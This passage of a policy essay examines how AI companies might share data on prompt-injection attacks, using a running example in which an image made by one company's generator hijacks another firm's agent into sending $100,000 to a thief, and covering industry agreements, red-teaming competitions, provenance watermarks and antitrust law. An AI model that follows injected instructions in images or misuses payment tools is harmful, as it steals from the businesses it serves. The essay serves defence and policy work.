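If Companies A and B were both members, B could probably send A the image under either of the first two headings. But B wouldn't have to, and the Forum describes the agreement as narrow, meant for key risks to national security and public safety. One theft of $100,000 is small by that standard. B would have a better reason to share the image if it was working against thousands of businesses.

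The agreement also limits what a company may do with the information it receives. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. A could use B's report to improve its detection of misuse or to build a profile of the attacker. The list doesn't mention warning the attacker's other targets or helping a victim recover money. The agreement might still allow these uses, but its full text isn't public, as a commenter pointed out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*.

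Little is public about how members have used the agreement. In February 2026, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that they had shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. It didn't say how often they had shared information or describe any cases. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, requests that could come from either an attacker or a defender. That work concerns biological and advanced cyber risks, but A has the same difficulty with a customer who asks for a picture of an invoice.

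In April 2026, Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also working through the Forum to stop some Chinese competitors from extracting their models' outputs, which competitors can use to train their own models. To catch this copying, a company has to spot suspicious patterns across many accounts, and it could look for people who develop prompt injections in much the same way. But the copying threatens the companies' own profits, whereas A loses no money from the theft from D unless D can make A pay.

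The Forum's small membership also limits its usefulness. In the Bankr theft, neither xAI, whose chatbot wrote the text, nor Bankr, whose agent sent the money, was a member. In the running example, Companies C and D would normally be non-members too, so C would have to tell B about the theft before B could tell A. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, but it will start with other leading AI developers, so most companies in C's position would be left out.

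In its 2026 brief, the Forum argues that voluntary sharing suits incidents too minor for the law to require a report. The theft from D is that minor, falling far below California's threshold. But the Forum's own agreement is aimed at much larger risks, so the theft could easily be covered by neither the law nor the agreement.

### Public reports on banned accounts

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports on people who have misused their models. These reports often describe what the people did before the company closed their accounts. Anyone can read the reports, including C and D. The Forum has also arranged for researchers at other member companies to hear about the findings in OpenAI's reports.

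The Forum's director cited several such reports in testimony to a US House subcommittee in June (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). One, from Anthropic, described fairly unskilled criminals who had used AI to develop and sell ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Another, from Google, described malicious software that used AI models to write parts of its code while it was running.

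Reports like these could help B and C recognise a new kind of attack. They would rarely help D find the thief, because the companies don't usually name the customers they ban and may publish a report long after the theft. The reports also cover only misuse that a company noticed and chose to publish, so they give little idea of how often customers use a generator to attack other companies' agents.

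### Tests of each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results in August 2025. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards so the other could see how the models behaved without them.

OpenAI tested whether models kept to the developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, and Anthropic's Claude 4 models did slightly better than OpenAI's o3. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than it expected to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests. The first result concerns a model under attack and the second a model used to attack, but neither company published a test that combined the two. They could have measured cross-vendor harm directly by asking one company's model to write injections and trying them on the other company's agent in a closed environment.

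Governments have helped organise larger tests. In 2025, Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute ran a public competition to make AI agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents, and more than 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. Attacks that worked on one agent often worked on others. This is a strong argument for companies to share the attacks they find, because a company that discovers an attack on its own agent has probably learned something about its competitors' agents too.

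Gray Swan's later shared benchmark lets developers learn from such attacks before a criminal tries them. Competitions and benchmarks can therefore make a theft like D's less likely, but they don't help anyone trace the thief afterwards.

### The American plan for a sharing centre

Many industries, such as banks and hospitals, have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), through which companies warn one another about attacks. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that the Department of Homeland Security set up a similar centre for AI, but it set no date.

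An executive order of June 2026 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", as CGTN (2026) reported. Companies can volunteer to work with it to find and fix software flaws. The clearinghouse is narrower than the centre that the Action Plan proposed, and D's image isn't a software flaw that anyone can fix.

Meserole advised Congress that month to strengthen existing channels, because building on trusted relationships would be faster than creating new institutions. He's probably right that this would be faster, but those relationships are mostly among large AI companies and between them and the government. A new centre would add little for D if it admitted only the Forum's current members, but it could be worth the wait if it accepted reports from businesses like D and included companies that make image generators.

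### The White House accord and other alliances

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, but the accord doesn't appear to require them to share attack data with each other.

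The controls should stop a company's models from hacking other systems in unintended ways. That is a sensible response to the break-ins of July 2026, but in the running example, a human attacker deliberately uses A's generator.

On 3 December, the White House published deadlines for the accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company must form its safety team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor could check how a company handles reports from outsiders, but only if the company or the new standards made that part of the job.

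Earlier voluntary commitments, which fifteen companies made to the Biden administration in 2023, went further on sharing. The companies promised to share information across the industry, including about attempts to get around safeguards. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced the commitments of eight of them, including Adobe and Stability AI, which make image generators and belong to neither the Forum nor the accord.

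Other groups are forming. More than 30 companies joined a security alliance led by Nvidia in July 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face. Uko (2026), in *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*, points out that the alliance doesn't include the three companies whose models run most of the leading agents.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning their own standards body. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body like the one American stockbrokers use to regulate themselves. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If they gave it real power over its members, it could require them to answer requests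 to trace an image.

### How provenance marks work

OpenAI attaches provenance metadata to its images in a format from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. It also adds SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google DeepMind developed and uses on Google's own images. OpenAI and Google, though competitors, therefore already share a tool that could help D.

Suppose Company A is OpenAI. The marks would work like this:

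1. OpenAI's system makes the image and adds the watermark, a pattern in the pixels that people can't see but a detector can.
2. OpenAI attaches the C2PA metadata and signs it digitally. The signature is tied to the image, so a later check will show if someone has changed either.
3. The attacker sends the image to D, and D loses its money.
4. D uploads the original file to OpenAI's public verification page, or C submits it through OpenAI's programming interface.
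5. OpenAI's software checks the signature and looks for the watermark.
6. If it finds either, D asks OpenAI to look for the account that requested the image.

The two marks have different strengths:

| | C2PA metadata | SynthID watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | In the file, alongside the image | In the pixels |
| What it can tell D | Which company and model made the image, and when | That the image came from OpenAI |
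| Who can read it | Anyone with software that supports the standard | Anyone, through OpenAI's verification page |
| How it gets lost | Screenshots, and services that remove metadata | Heavy changes to the image |

The time in the metadata could be especially helpful, because a sample result in OpenAI's *Content provenance* gives it to the second. OpenAI's tools make 4 billion images a week, or about 6,600 a second on average, so the time alone would rule out nearly every other image made that week. OpenAI could then compare the file with its records, if it has kept them. OpenAI expects the watermark to be more likely than the metadata to survive a screenshot, which may be all D has.

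A failed search doesn't show that a person made the image. The marks may have been lost, or the image may have come from another company's generator. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* points out that OpenAI's checks cover only its own products, so D might have to try several companies' tools. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on a private computer, the image might never have had a mark.

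A successful search could also mislead D. According to OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT Images*, a mark indicates that OpenAI's tools generated or exported the content. It doesn't show who wrote the words in the picture. If the attacker added the injection afterwards, the edit would break the metadata's signature, but the watermark might survive and point to OpenAI, even though OpenAI never saw the injection. D should therefore treat the mark as a reason to ask questions, and a court should see A's records before blaming A.

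OpenAI also has a watermark for text, a pattern in the model's word choices that can survive copying and some editing. This might eventually help investigators trace an injection that someone wrote with a chatbot. But many injections are only a few sentences long, which makes the pattern harder to detect, and the attacker can rewrite them.

### Why a mark doesn't name the customer

OpenAI's sample result names the company and the model but no user or account. It makes sense to leave the customer out because anyone can check a mark. If the mark contained a name, everyone who received an image could find out who had made it. This would expose people who make political cartoons or pictures about their health, just to catch a very small number of thieves. The thieves might still avoid being identified by using false names or stolen accounts.

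A company could instead give each image a random number that only that company can match to an account. D could send A the number, and A could find the account without publishing anything about the customer. A would have to keep the matching records, which someone could steal. It could reduce that risk by deleting each record after, say, a year, unless someone had reported the image.

Privacy also limits what the companies can tell one another. If A finds the account used in the attack, it can describe the attack to B without including the customer's name, address or other conversations. B usually needs only that description to protect its model.

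### Rivals and absent companies

The Forum's 2026 brief warns that sharing information soon loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. Those fears are reasonable. If B tells A how an attacker hijacked B's model, A learns about a weakness in a competitor's product. A may also fear the legal consequences of receiving the report.

The agreement bars A from using B's report to win customers, which addresses the first problem but does less for the second. A government could help by promising that accepting a report won't by itself increase a company's liability. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does this for companies that make reports. But the protection shouldn't cover a company that receives a clear report and keeps serving the thief.

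Some of the most important companies are outside these arrangements. The Forum has no Chinese members, and its work on copying treats some Chinese developers as opponents. It also doesn't include Black Forest Labs or Stability AI, whose image models people can run on their own computers. Running a model this way doesn't involve an account, so these companies couldn't trace an image used in an attack to one. They could still help by studying how attackers use their models and warning the companies that build agents.

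American companies might also worry that export controls restrict what they can tell foreign developers. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on this and on antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrict competition.

### Does antitrust law stand in the way?

Sharing attack data carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing to slow AI development, although both involve competitors talking about safety. If companies agree to slow down, customers may get worse products or wait longer for better ones, and preventing that kind of harm is a central purpose of antitrust law. Honest customers lose nothing if B sends A an image that a thief used.

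A lawsuit over slowing AI development may still make companies nervous about working together. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

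Altman's view seems right for attack data. In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. That statement predates AI agents, but a malicious image is similar to the malicious files and email addresses that security companies have long exchanged.

The risk rises when companies go beyond sharing facts and start agreeing on how to treat customers. This table gives a rough ranking:

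| What competitors share or agree | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| An image that someone used in a theft | Very low |
| The name of a customer whom one company has banned | Low, if each company makes its own decision |
| A promise that all of them will refuse that customer | Moderate |
| A common list of requests that their generators will refuse | Moderate, and higher if it blocks useful work |
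| A promise to delay new models | High |

Suppose A bans a security tester by mistake and tells five competitors, which have promised to refuse anyone A bans. The tester could lose access to every leading generator because of one company's error. If A instead shares only its evidence and each competitor decides for itself, some of them may notice the mistake.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' answers to a question about AI companies in *AI & Antitrust* in November 2026. Most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption for these companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance should be enough to let companies share attack data. B doesn't need a broad exemption to send A a picture, and such an exemption could protect companies that used safety meetings to discuss prices or release dates.

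In the running example, antitrust law is an even weaker excuse for A and C not to share information. They may not compete, since A makes pictures and C sells an agent that handles correspondence. C can send A the image without joining an agreement among competitors.

### What is still missing

None of these arrangements publicly offers a named contact at each generator company who will try to trace an image to an account when a victim asks. None sets a deadline for a reply or commits the company to keep its records while the police apply for a court order. D can use OpenAI's verification page to find out that OpenAI's tools made an image, but then has to rely on whichever support or reporting channel it can find.

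Companies that register website names already have duties of this kind. Their contracts with ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's naming system, require them to publish a contact for abuse reports and to investigate those reports promptly. Registrars can't prevent every fraudulent website, but victims know where to report one.

The Forum could ask the same of its six members without waiting for a change in antitrust law or a new government centre. Its members already share a secure channel, so B could pass on a report that C had sent to the wrong company. For D, though, the contact would have to be open to people outside the Forum. It would also need to cover ordinary thefts, which the present agreement mostly leaves out.
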